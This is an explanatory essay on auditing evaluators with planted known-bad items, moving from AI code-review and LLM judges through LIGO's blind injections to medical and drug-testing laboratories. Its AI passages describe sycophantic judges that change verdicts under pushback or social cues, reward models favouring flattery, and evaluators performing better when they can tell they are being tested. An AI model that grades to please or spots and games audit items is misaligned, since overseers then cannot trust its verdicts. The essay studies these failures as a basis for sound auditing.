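# Planting known-bad items to audit the honesty of AI evaluators

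## What a planted item measures

Planting known-bad items is a way to check an evaluator, meaning any person, laboratory or AI system that gives verdicts or scores on items. An auditor prepares some items that a sound evaluator should reject, mixes them into the evaluator's ordinary work and counts how many get through. For example, the US federal rule on vehicle emissions testing, *§ 51.363 Quality assurance* (eCFR), requires inspection programmes to send undercover auditors to test stations in "covert vehicles set to fail". The auditors know each car's malfunction, so if an inspector passes the car, they learn that something has gone wrong at that station without rechecking any customers' cars.

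Physicists, medical laboratories, forensic laboratories and survey researchers have used versions of the method for decades. It has a newer use because AI systems now judge a great deal of work that few people look at afterwards. An AI grader is a language model asked to judge a piece of work and give a verdict or score. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, after "large language model". At PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, an AI reviewer can now approve code changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The arrangement is based on a system inside Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model.

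The pressure behind such arrangements is volume. Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, explains that developers can now generate code far faster than their teams can review it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. (The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in making review look like a problem.)

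Someone has to check the graders, and some obvious ways of doing it are weak. One is to compare their marks with people's. AI tends to mark students' essays higher than human markers do (Times Higher Education, *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, 2026), but perhaps the humans were harsh. Without an independent record of what each essay deserved, nobody can say who erred. Another way is to check whether a model gives the same judgment twice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments, found that highly consistent models often had a severe bias toward answers in a certain position on the page.

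### Answer keys, open tests and blind tests

A known-answer item, whose correct verdict the auditor knows before the evaluator sees it, avoids both problems. If the correct verdict is "reject" or "mark down", it is a known-bad item. For example, an auditor might take a working program, alter one line so that the program skips the last entry of every list, and submit it for review. The auditor records the correct verdict, "reject", in an answer key.

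The key can be wrong. If another part of the program already handles the last entry, the altered line does no harm, and a grader that passes the program is right. The auditor still counts a miss.

AI developers already use items with known answers, but usually outside live work. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, describes the standard routine, in which developers collect a "golden set" of expert-vetted examples, confirm that the grader's verdicts match the experts' labels reasonably well, and then deploy the grader. Planted items are instead mixed into the grader's ordinary work.

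Evaluators may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as they do in an open test. A blind test looks like ordinary work, so the evaluator cannot tell which items the auditor planted. For crime laboratories, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes blind testing as using fake evidence whose correct classification the tester knows. But most proficiency tests taken by accredited forensic laboratories are open. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that their packaging and paperwork do not resemble routine cases, and that analysts may work differently on them, which may inflate accuracy. Under the emissions rule, auditors openly watch inspectors at work at least twice a year in each test lane. They also send covert cars, changing cars and drivers often so that station staff do not come to recognise them. With an AI grader, an open test might begin with the words "this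 is a test of your grading", while in a blind test the sabotaged program would arrive in the review queue with the usual description attached.

Reward models need checking too, and people see even less of their work. A reward model scores each answer, and developers use the scores to train another model toward high-scoring answers. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan adds up, and the plan leaves out the rent. If the reward model gives 8.1 to a reply that praises the plan and 5.4 to one that mentions the rent, training will push the other model toward praise. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice from chatbots, cites an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters, and models trained on their choices, often prefer flattering answers to truthful corrections.

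Researchers call this sort of flattery sycophancy, which *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes as yielding to the user against the model's own answer. An evaluator is sycophantic when it gives a verdict because that verdict pleases someone, against what it would otherwise conclude. For example, a sycophantic grader might fail an unsigned essay, then pass the same essay when it comes with the note "I wrote this and I am proud of it". The note is a social cue, a detail that shows which verdict someone wants. The definition concerns what moves the verdict and doesn't require the model to have feelings about the author.

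### What accuracy hides

An item is good or bad, and the evaluator passes or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a grader receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them bad. It passes 98% of the good ones and rejects 25% of the bad ones.

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good submissions | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Bad submissions | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 957 | 43 | 1,000 |

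The catch rate is the share of bad items that the grader rejects, here 25 out of 100. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity. The miss rate is the remainder, 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of good items that the grader rejects, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. It equals one minus the specificity. The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome an author labels "positive". *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses the term for a buggy program that the reviewer accepts, whereas a doctor uses it for a healthy patient whose test indicates disease.

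The grader in the table is right on 882 + 25 = 907 submissions, or 90.7%, which is only slightly better than the 90% a grader would get by passing everything without reading it. Of the 957 submissions the first grader passes, 75 are bad, or 7.8%, compared with 10% if there were no grading at all.

Accuracy conceals the failure because it averages over whatever mix of items happens to come in, and good items dominate the mix. The share of bad items in ordinary work is the base rate. Changing it changes the accuracy of both graders, although neither behaves any differently:

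| Base rate of bad items | Accuracy of the grader above | Accuracy when passing everything | Catch rate of the grader above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.5% | 98% | 25% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90% | 25% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 50% | 25% |

When 2% of submissions are bad, passing everything is the more accurate policy. But an auditor who plants 100 known-bad items of the same kind will see the evaluator approve about 75 of them. To learn as much from ordinary submissions when 10% are bad, the auditor would have to check roughly 1,000 of them to find 100 bad ones.

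The example is close to real measurements. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had 14 models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and the labelling for five of those took an estimated 200 person-hours. Most of the judging models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid. Overall accuracy still looked fine because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of the invalid would be right just under 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may well do better, but wherever bad items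 are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

Accuracy can also lead a developer to choose the wrong grader. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two AI judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. The first judge catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable items. The second catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, even though it misses 36 violations and the first misses only 20. They recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of good items passed. By that measure the first judge scores higher, 81% to 75%. The grader in the worked example has a balanced accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 50% for a grader that passes everything.

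Whether the vigilant judge is better depends on the job. It catches 16 more violations than the other judge but raises 64 more false flags, or four for each extra violation caught. Collot and colleagues want a judge that can show which of several models misbehaves more often, and their measure suits that purpose. A team that pays a person to check every flag might reasonably choose the other judge.

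This is also why an auditor needs known-good items alongside the bad. A grader that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. AI graders sometimes reject correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that Claude 4.5 rejected 26.2% of correct solutions to a standard set of short programming problems, and 36% when the prompt asked for an explanation as well as a verdict.

A catch rate applies only to the kind of bad item that the auditor planted. If every planted essay claims that Napoleon won at Waterloo, nearly any grader will catch them all, and the auditor will learn little about how the grader handles a subtly circular argument. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* points out that a proficiency test can tell the best performers from the worst only if its items vary in difficulty. The emissions rule similarly requires covert cars to cover a full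 range of introduced malfunctions across different vehicle technologies.

### Skill, effort and honesty

Suppose the auditor has done all this properly and the grader has missed 75 of 100 planted items. There are at least three possible explanations, and telling them apart is the main difficulty of the subject. The grader may be unable to recognise the faults, it may be able to but not have looked hard enough, or it may have recognised them and approved the work anyway because somebody wanted it approved.

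Accounting theorists have long made a similar split, defining the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor discovers a breach and also reports it. With effort added, and leaving aside bad items that an evaluator rejects by luck, the catch rate is a product of three probabilities:

catch rate = P(examines the item properly) × P(notices the fault, having examined it) × P(rejects the item, having noticed the fault)

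Graders with different failings can have the same catch rate of 25%. One may read everything and report every fault it finds, but recognise only a quarter of the faults. Another may recognise and report every fault in what it reads, but read only a quarter of the submissions and pass the rest. A third may read everything and spot every fault, but report only one in four. A grader that reads 63% of the submissions, recognises 63% of the faults in them and reports 63% of those it recognises also catches about 25%. The remedy for the first grader is a more capable model, for the second more time or computation, and for the third a change in who it is trying to satisfy.

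The best illustration comes from people. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 such plants and left about half of them under this arrangement. Towards the end of the second year they sent independent agencies, unannounced, to repeat the measurements at a random sample of those unreformed plants. The comparison showed that 29% of audit reports there falsely put pollution below the legal limit. (These repeat visits were not planted items, since nobody tampered with a chimney, but they supplied the same thing, a trustworthy answer to hold against the auditor's.)

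All three explanations are plausible at first sight. Measuring pollution takes some expertise. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. And many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would please a client and a regulator would be unlikely to question them.

At the other half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, checked a fifth of readings without notice and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as compliant. Auditors who worked in both groups of plants during the same period reported more truthfully under the new rules, so lack of skill cannot have been the main problem. It is harder to separate effort from honesty, because the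 new fee covered the cost of actually measuring and the new arrangement removed the client's power to dismiss an unwelcome auditor. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

For AI graders the evidence is even more ambiguous. Jain and colleagues call the pattern in their data "agreeableness", which suggests a wish to please, but they define it as judges confirming valid feedback more reliably than they reject invalid feedback. Lack of skill could well explain that pattern, since by their own account a judge must work out what a student meant the code to do, what it does instead, and whether the suggested repair would help.

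Something besides skill seems to affect whether a grader abandons a verdict under pressure. In *Jagged Judges*, nine models changed their verdicts 2–9% of the time when the researchers merely repeated or trivially altered the request, and 25–71% of the time under scripted pushback, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. The changes were mostly away from the correct answer. This is not conclusive evidence of flattery, because the researchers chose items on which graders were likely to be uncertain, and an evaluator unsure about a hard case might sensibly defer to three reviewers. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) objects on similar grounds to benchmarks that record every agreement with a false premise as sycophancy, since some models know the right answer and yield, while others never knew it. To tell those cases apart, an auditor needs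 to test the same item again, for instance without the social cue, as well as count the planted items that got through.

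## Physical measurement: check standards and LIGO's secret test signals

The simplest planted item is a stable metal weight, called a check standard. A laboratory that weighs objects for customers weighs the check standard repeatedly among them and plots each result on a chart. Suppose past weighings of a 100-gram check standard average 0.3 milligrams above 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.1 milligrams. The laboratory might set limits three standard deviations either side of that average, at 0.0 and 0.6 milligrams above 100 grams. If today's weighing is 0.8 milligrams above, something has probably changed, perhaps the balance or the room temperature. The staff should then hold back all customer results since the last good check until they find the cause.

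The accepted value of a check standard often comes from the laboratory's own past weighings, so the chart can reveal a change but not an error present from the start. A balance that has always read 2 milligrams too high will still produce a steady chart. From the 1960s, the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) addressed this with its measurement assurance programmes. The Bureau measured a stable object and sent it to a laboratory, which measured it by its usual routine. Comparing the two values revealed any constant offset, and check standards were used to detect changes between these comparisons.

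The auditor then has to decide how big a discrepancy matters. ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of such comparisons, and ISO/IEC 17043, which covers the organisations that run them, describe two common scores. The first is the z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

Here σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable for the job. If a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, σ is 0.8 and a laboratory reports 12.0, then z = 2.0 / 0.8 = 2.5. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

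The E_n number instead takes account of how accurate each side claims to be:

E_n = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Each U is an expanded uncertainty, the margin that the laboratory or the reference body states around its value, usually set to contain the true value about 95% of the time. Suppose a laboratory finds that a weight is 1.2 milligrams over 100 grams, give or take 0.6 milligrams, and the reference value is 0.4 milligrams over, give or take 0.3. Then E_n = 0.8 / √(0.36 + 0.09), or about 1.2. Since this is greater than 1, the difference between the two values exceeds their combined uncertainty, and the laboratory fails.

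If the same laboratory had claimed a margin of 1.0 milligram, its E_n would have been about 0.8 and it would have passed with the same wrong answer. So E_n tests whether a laboratory states its accuracy honestly, and an inaccurate laboratory can pass by claiming a wide enough margin. This doesn't work with a z-score, because the organiser chooses σ.

Check standards are normally open tests, since the technician knows which weight is which. This does little harm when the test is of a balance, which will give the same reading whether or not the technician knows. It matters much more when people must decide which readings to believe.

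### Hiding signals in a detector

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has detectors at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, that look for gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. A passing wave very slightly changes the length of one arm of a detector relative to the other, and lasers measure the difference. By 2007 nobody had detected a wave directly, so the scientists had no real examples to practise on.

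LIGO's scientists could imitate gravitational-wave signals by pushing on a detector's mirrors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes these "hardware injections", which test everything from the mirrors to the analysis software. LIGO usually keeps a public record of them, but only a small team knows about a blind injection. Evans writes in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* that blind injections are meant to test "the human parts of the detection process" as well as the equipment.

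Unlike a sabotaged program in a review queue, a blind injection is something the analysts are supposed to accept, so it tests whether they overlook signals. LIGO uses another kind of known-answer item to test for the opposite error, mistaking noise for a wave. Analysts shift one site's data by several seconds relative to the other's and search again. A real wave travels between the sites in about a hundredth of a second or less, so any match in the shifted data is normally an accident. The number of these matches shows how often noise alone would produce one in the real search.

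This works only for noise that affects the detectors independently. In *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, Weinstein (2017) recalls an event from 2003 that passed a search with strictly predefined rules. The cause was the sound of a propeller plane, which disturbed both detectors then at Hanford just as the noise at Livingston happened to rise slightly. The pilot was lost, and the search had no rule to exclude aircraft noise because private planes were not allowed to fly over Hanford.

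### Why the number of planted signals might be zero

*Blind Injection*, a short set of slides from the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, describes the 2007 plan and credits it to the physicist Patrick Brady. A committee would generate realistic signals, choose their properties at random within limits, and give LIGO's director the times and details. The analysts would take any candidate through their own search group, a detection committee and the whole collaboration before asking the director whether it was fake.

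The committee would also draw the number of signals at random from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a period given their average rate. With a mean of one, there was a 37% chance of no planted signals, 37% of one, 18% of two and about 8% of more. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) explains that the organisers concealed even whether any signals had been planted.

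If the organizers had promised exactly one planted signal, analysts who found a strong event would have assumed it was the fake and might have skimped on the checking that the exercise was meant to test. Analysts who found nothing would have known they had missed something and might have loosened their criteria until an event turned up. Because the Poisson draw can give zero, a strong event may be real and an empty list may be correct. Analysts also can't infer how many planted signals they have missed from how many they have found, provided they have the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others.

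Even with signals planted at random, a detected event was unlikely to be real. *Gravitational Waves* (Riles, 2013) gives a plausible range for the original LIGO detectors of 0.0002 to 0.2 detectable mergers a year between neutron stars, the very dense remnants of some dead stars. If organisers plant an average of one signal a year and analysts find every signal, real or fake, then, counting only these mergers, an event has a 0.2 / 1.2 = 17% chance of being real at the top of the range and a 0.02% chance at the bottom. Planting an average of 0.1 a year would raise the 17% to 67%, but about 90% of years would then have no test. Where real findings are rare, an auditor has to choose between running more tests and keeping the evaluator's findings credible.

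### 2007: a signal lost to an earthquake

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) reports a search for merging stars and black holes in five months of data that included two blind injections. One was a brief burst, which the search was not designed to find. *Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis* (2013) dates the burst to 22 September 2007 and gives its nickname as the "equinox event".

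The other planted signal imitated two objects, of 5.1 and 1.1 times the mass of the sun, spiralling together. It happened to be added while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. LIGO discards data from times when its instruments are likely to be unreliable, and one of these data-quality vetoes covered the period, so the signal never reached the main list of events seen at both sites.

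As a backup, the analysts had planned to search the vetoed periods for any especially loud events, but the organisers revealed the answers after the main list was ready and before this search. When the analysts did search those periods, the planted signal was the only event that stood out from the noise. It had also appeared in a separate list of events seen only by the two Hanford detectors, for which the analysts had no reliable estimate of the noise because the detectors stood side by side and shared disturbances.

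It is hard to say whether this was a catch or a miss. Abadie and colleagues write that the event would have attracted interest, and that they would probably have dismissed the seismic activity as its cause. That is plausible because the signal was louder than any accidental match in the shifted data, but they knew the answer when they investigated. The organisers revealed the key early, so they lost the chance to find out whether people who did not know the answer would have overridden the veto.

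The exercise was still informative about the veto. That category of veto cut the data from 115.2 days to 101.1, so a signal arriving at a random time had about a 12% chance of landing in a discarded period. If the organisers had planted signals only in clean data, the search would have looked more effective than it was.

### 2010: the Big Dog

On 16 September 2010, LIGO's software detected a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. The signal rose in pitch, as a merger's should, and seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They knew it might be a blind injection and agreed to treat it as real. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* reports that the scientists alerted several robotic telescopes and the Swift space telescope, which photographed the sky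 to look for an afterglow.

The hardest task was estimating how often noise could produce such an event. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), the usual 100 time shifts could show only that it happened less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried every possible shift, in steps of five seconds, on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. They found five accidental matches at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had in effect searched six categories of event, they multiplied the rate by six, to about once in 7,000 years. The analysis covered a little under half a year, so the chance that noise would produce anything so convincing in that time was about 7 in 100,000.

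All five matches paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with an unrelated glitch at Livingston. A real wave should not be counted in an estimate of the noise, but if the candidate was a glitch, leaving it out would make the event look more impressive than it was. When the analysts left it out, they found no match as strong. Riles reports that extrapolation suggested a rate about a hundred times lower, though it could not establish one. The analysts used the higher, more cautious rate, which included the candidate's signal.

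The scientists still had doubts, because Livingston had recorded a loud glitch nine seconds before the event and the signal matched an older approximation of the physics better than the most advanced one. They investigated, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish, provided that the envelope that would reveal a planted signal turned out to be empty. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting in Arcadia, California, with 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video, LIGO's director opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog was a fake.

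One success in one trial is weak evidence of the catch rate. LIGO measures that rate by adding large numbers of simulated signals to the data in software, which takes few resources. But those simulations cannot show whether several hundred people will agree on a standard of proof, or apply it to an event they badly want to be real. Weinstein describes how the prospect of a Nobel Prize tempted scientists to believe in the event, while the prospect of a good night's sleep tempted them to assume it was fake. In Weinstein's view, the genius of the exercise was that it gave each scientist a reason to doubt whichever belief they started with.

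### When the answer key is wrong

The analysts had thought both objects were black holes, but the key in the envelope listed one as a neutron star and placed the source far from Canis Major.

The fault lay largely in the planted signal, which the team had made using old software with two bugs: an outdated model of the signal and a sign error that altered its apparent direction. According to the collaboration's public account, the sign error affected one detector. A later technical analysis, *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013), reports that the signals at Hanford and Livingston both had the wrong sign, which made them inconsistent with the signal at Virgo, a detector in Italy. It also reports that another bug had set part of the waveform to zero. When the analysts repeated their work with the same outdated model and flipped the signs, they recovered the correct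 masses of 24.8 and 1.7 suns.

The key correctly recorded that there was a signal but was misleading about what it looked like. An auditor who marked the analysts strictly against it would have penalised them for the auditor's own errors. Wrong keys also occur in drug testing, with worse consequences. The puzzling match with an older approximation was a trace of the forgery, since there is no reason to expect a real signal to follow outdated software. The scientists noticed the oddity without concluding that the event was fake, but an evaluator trying to recognise planted items could have used it.

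A key can also be incomplete. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with modern software, after removing every injection they could find on record. They found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would imitate it less than once in a billion years. If real, it would have predated the first acknowledged detection by eight years. They then found the same signal in the channel that had carried blind injections to one of the Livingston mirrors, and concluded that it was a malformed, undocumented blind injection.

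That is probably right, although the 2007 plan called for signals while three detectors were running and only Livingston was on at the time, so it may have been a failed attempt or a rehearsal. Either way, somebody planted a signal and left it out of the records, and nearly two decades later other researchers had to work hard to trace it and lost an apparent discovery. Planted items need to be traceable long after the test ends, especially if other people will reuse the data.

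### Secrecy by agreement

Fong and colleagues could settle the matter because the evidence had always been in the data, where the original analysts could also have found it. The 2007 slides specify an "honor system", with encryption to be added eventually. Evans describes blind injections as "only blind by convention", since any member of the collaboration willing to break the rules could look for them.

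There is no sign that anyone peeked, and the scientists had good reason not to. They had designed the test for their own benefit, and peeking would have spoiled a rehearsal for the most important announcement of their careers. By contrast, an emissions inspector who passes bad cars for money would want to see a list of the undercover cars. An honour system is suitable for testing whether a willing evaluator is competent, but it is a poor test of honesty because it relies on the evaluator being honest.

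### The real signal that looked like a test

On 14 September 2015, days before Advanced LIGO's first observing run was due to begin, both sites recorded a strong signal. It was the first gravitational wave anyone had directly detected, but Evans writes that many, if not all, of the scientists who knew of it assumed it was fake. This was a sensible guess, because they had seen many injections and never a real wave.

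Their leaders told them that nobody had convened a blind injection team. As Weinstein recalls, the scientists still had doubts and asked to inspect the injection channel. They were told "Go right ahead" and found nothing there. They then considered a second, more secret channel (there was none), a disgruntled former employee, and an evil genius.

Evans checked whether a false signal had been inserted into the control system, by accident or malice. LIGO constantly adjusts its mirrors in response to the light reaching its sensors, and records the commands at many points along the way. A real wave first appears in the light, so all the later commands should follow from it. A signal inserted further along would produce commands that didn't match the light. Evans calculated what 30 of the recorded signals should have been on 14 September, and all were consistent with a real wave. To test whether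 this analysis could detect a fake, he ran it on a deliberate injection made to resemble the event, and the discrepancy was obvious. The check could have missed a signal injected with a laser that pushes directly on a mirror, but that laser has its own monitor, which showed nothing unusual.

The suspicion did little harm in this case because the wave came from two black holes, which the scientists did not expect to give off light, and the recordings preserved the evidence while the doubters checked it. When neutron stars merge, astronomers want an alert within a minute or two, before the afterglow fades, and a team that pauses to check whether the signal is a drill may lose observations that nobody can repeat. Fake signals also take up other people's time, as when telescopes searched for the Big Dog's afterglow in 2010.

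Biwer and colleagues report that Advanced LIGO carried out no blind injections in its first observing run and had no plans for any in future runs. A likely reason is that the drawbacks had come to outweigh the benefits. Before 2015, the scientists needed fake signals because they had no real ones to rehearse on. Once they were detecting real waves, each detection exercised the whole process, and a policy of no blind injections meant they no longer had to suspect that a colleague had planted a strong signal.

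LIGO still injects some test signals openly. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) reports that the only ones in the data from the second part of LIGO's fourth observing run are steady signals imitating 18 spinning neutron stars. LIGO publishes the properties of these simulated stars, so anyone can check whether an analysis recovers the signals at the right strength, much as a technician checks a balance against a known weight.

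## Medical and drug-testing laboratories: announced and blind samples

Medical laboratories take announced tests several times a year. Researchers have occasionally sent them the same samples in disguise. Comparing the results can show how much better the laboratories do when they know they are being tested.

Laboratories call the announced tests proficiency testing. In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require it for many common tests. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008) describe the process in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*. For most substances, an approved provider sends each laboratory five samples at least three times a year. The laboratory reports its results to the provider, which scores them and sends the scores to the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services.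 The usual pass mark is four out of five.

In MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* (2013), scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explain the penalties to laboratory staff. A laboratory usually faces no penalty for failing a single round, but it receives a citation if it fails two out of three consecutive rounds. For blood groups, where a mistake can kill, the pass mark is five out of five.

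The provider also needs to establish the correct result for each sample. It occasionally measures the sample by the most accurate method known, but more often it averages the participants' own results, after removing outliers, or relies on a panel of at least ten referee laboratories. The provider can grade the sample only if 80% of the participants or referees agree. Similarly, under the current Department of Health and Human Services rule for fungi, the correct species is the one that 80% of the referees or participants name.

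This makes the answer key a majority opinion. If nine laboratories in ten mistake one fungus for another, the tenth loses a mark for the correct answer. If the laboratories split evenly, none of them loses marks for that sample. This rule is fair when the sample was contaminated, but it also discards samples that were just difficult.

Numerical results are harder to grade because providers often freeze-dry their samples or add preservatives, and a treated sample can affect one brand of machine differently from another. Providers therefore tend to compare each laboratory only with others that use the same method. Suppose the true value is 100, users of one machine average 104 and users of another average 92. A laboratory that reports 93 on the second machine will look accurate, even if the machine also reads low on patients' blood. For a few substances, the College of American Pathologists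 has tried to avoid this problem by sending unmodified material from patients, so that all laboratories can be judged against the same target.

### Why laboratories take extra care

CLIA requires laboratories to test proficiency samples the same way they test patients' specimens. According to MLO, staff should mix the proficiency samples into the normal workload, should not give them to the "best techs", and should not repeat a measurement unless they would repeat it for a patient.

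But the staff know which samples came from the provider, and they have good reason to treat them differently. A wrong result for a patient may never be discovered, whereas the provider will check every result and report the score to a regulator. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs' Efficiency* (1986), Emil deVera, a toxicologist at California's health department, says that a laboratory with a "hotshot chemist" will have that person do the proficiency testing.

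In one respect, the law forbids laboratories to treat proficiency samples like patients' specimens. A laboratory that is unsure about a patient's specimen may send it to another laboratory for more tests, but it may not do this with a proficiency sample, because it could then copy a better laboratory's answer. Until Congress changed the law in 2012, the regulator had to revoke an offending laboratory's certificate for a year and ban its owner for two, even if the staff had innocently followed their usual routine.

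Proficiency scores have improved since CLIA took effect. Patients may have benefited too, but Westgard, a training website for laboratories, points out that laboratories might just be "teaching to the test". Announced samples cannot show whether patients' tests became more accurate, because scores would also rise if laboratories only got better at taking proficiency tests.

### Blood lead: the same sample sent twice

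*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) reports the cleanest comparison of announced and blind samples. The researchers disguised portions of up to 72 pools of blood from the public health laboratories of New York State and Wisconsin as routine patient specimens and submitted them to up to 42 certified laboratories. The same laboratories openly received portions of the same pools from their usual proficiency testing provider. Because the blind and announced samples came from the same pools, neither set was harder to test.

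The researchers scored both sets by the CLIA tolerance of the time, which was 4 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood or 10%, whichever was greater. If a sample contained 20 micrograms, any result from 16 to 24 was acceptable, and at 60 micrograms the range was 54 to 66. By this standard, 4.5% of the open results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% of the blind ones.

The pass mark magnifies this gap. A laboratory that gets each sample wrong 4.5% of the time, independently, will fail about 2% of its five-sample rounds. At an error rate of 17.7%, it will fail about 22%. Its chance of receiving a citation, which requires failing at least two rounds in three, rises from about 0.1% to 12%.

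In the study's first phase, 13 of the 22 laboratories performed significantly worse on the blind samples than on the open ones, and the other nine showed no significant difference. Seven of the 22 scored above 80% on open samples and below 80% on blind ones, and two of those seven had discrepancies large enough to call for further investigation.

Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that in most cases the differences are clinically insignificant and would probably not affect a laboratory's cumulative score. The clinical claim is plausible, because a result can fall just outside the tolerance without changing anybody's treatment. The first phase does not fully support the claim about scores, because only six of the 13 laboratories that did worse on blind samples might still have passed.

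The special efforts could have been simple. Suppose a laboratory's single measurements of a sample with 20 micrograms scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3. About 18% of them will be off by more than 4, which makes them unacceptable. If the technician reports the average of two measurements, the standard deviation falls to 3/√2, or about 2.1, and only about 6% of results will be off by that much. A second measurement could therefore produce most of a gap like the one in the study. Many people would consider it conscientious, but it breaks the CLIA rule unless patients' samples are also measured twice.

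Lack of skill is unlikely to explain a gap of this kind, because the same laboratories did much better on the same blood when the test was announced. Reduced effort on the blind samples may not explain all of it either. A disguised specimen goes through the same process as a patient's, including the order form and the final report, so a clerk may swap two labels even when the chemist makes no mistakes. An auditor measuring how often patients get wrong results should count those errors, but one checking whether the chemist is cutting corners should first trace where each error occurred.

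### Drug tests: missed drugs and a dispute about progress

An earlier study found a much larger gap in laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. These clinics prescribe methadone to people addicted to heroin and have to check that patients take the methadone and stay off heroin. In 1981 the chemist Joe Boone and colleagues at the CDC sent hundreds of urine samples containing methadone, heroin and other drugs to 13 laboratories that served 262 clinics.

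The Los Angeles Times reports that the laboratories averaged 98% accuracy on open samples but 69% on blind ones. The lowest score was 76% on open samples and 11% on blind ones. Only six of the 13 laboratories performed acceptably in detecting methadone, and only one or two did for barbiturates, amphetamines, cocaine, codeine and morphine. At least one laboratory scored 100% on blind samples, so the task was possible.

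By the time the results came out in 1985, under the heading of a "crisis in drug testing", laboratories had become more likely to confirm a positive result with a second test and more careful about contamination and mix-ups. Peter Bensinger, a former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration who had become a drug-testing consultant, objected that the study did not reflect the tests employers were ordering by then. Boone agreed that conditions had improved, but said he would be surprised if laboratories no longer did worse on blind samples. He admitted he had no current data.

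*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) reports a pilot study of fifty commercial laboratories that volunteered to take part. The researchers collected drug-free urine, added common drugs to some of it at levels comparable to casual use, and submitted samples both openly and blind. On the open samples, the laboratories did about as well as those in existing programmes. They were less accurate on the blind samples, and the extra errors were apparent false negatives.

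That supports Boone, with some reservations. Davis and colleagues report significant difficulties in carrying out the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones. A sample might lose some of its drug on a longer journey, or a laboratory might use a higher threshold than the researchers expected and correctly call the sample negative by its own standard. The totals would not distinguish either case from carelessness. The laboratories had also volunteered, so they may have been better than average.

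It makes sense that the extra errors would be misses, because a laboratory that is short of time takes less risk by missing drugs than by reporting them falsely. An employee who loses a job over a false positive is likely to protest, and the laboratory may have to defend its work in court, while an employee whose cocaine use went undetected has no reason to say anything.

### Fungi: where open and blind results agreed

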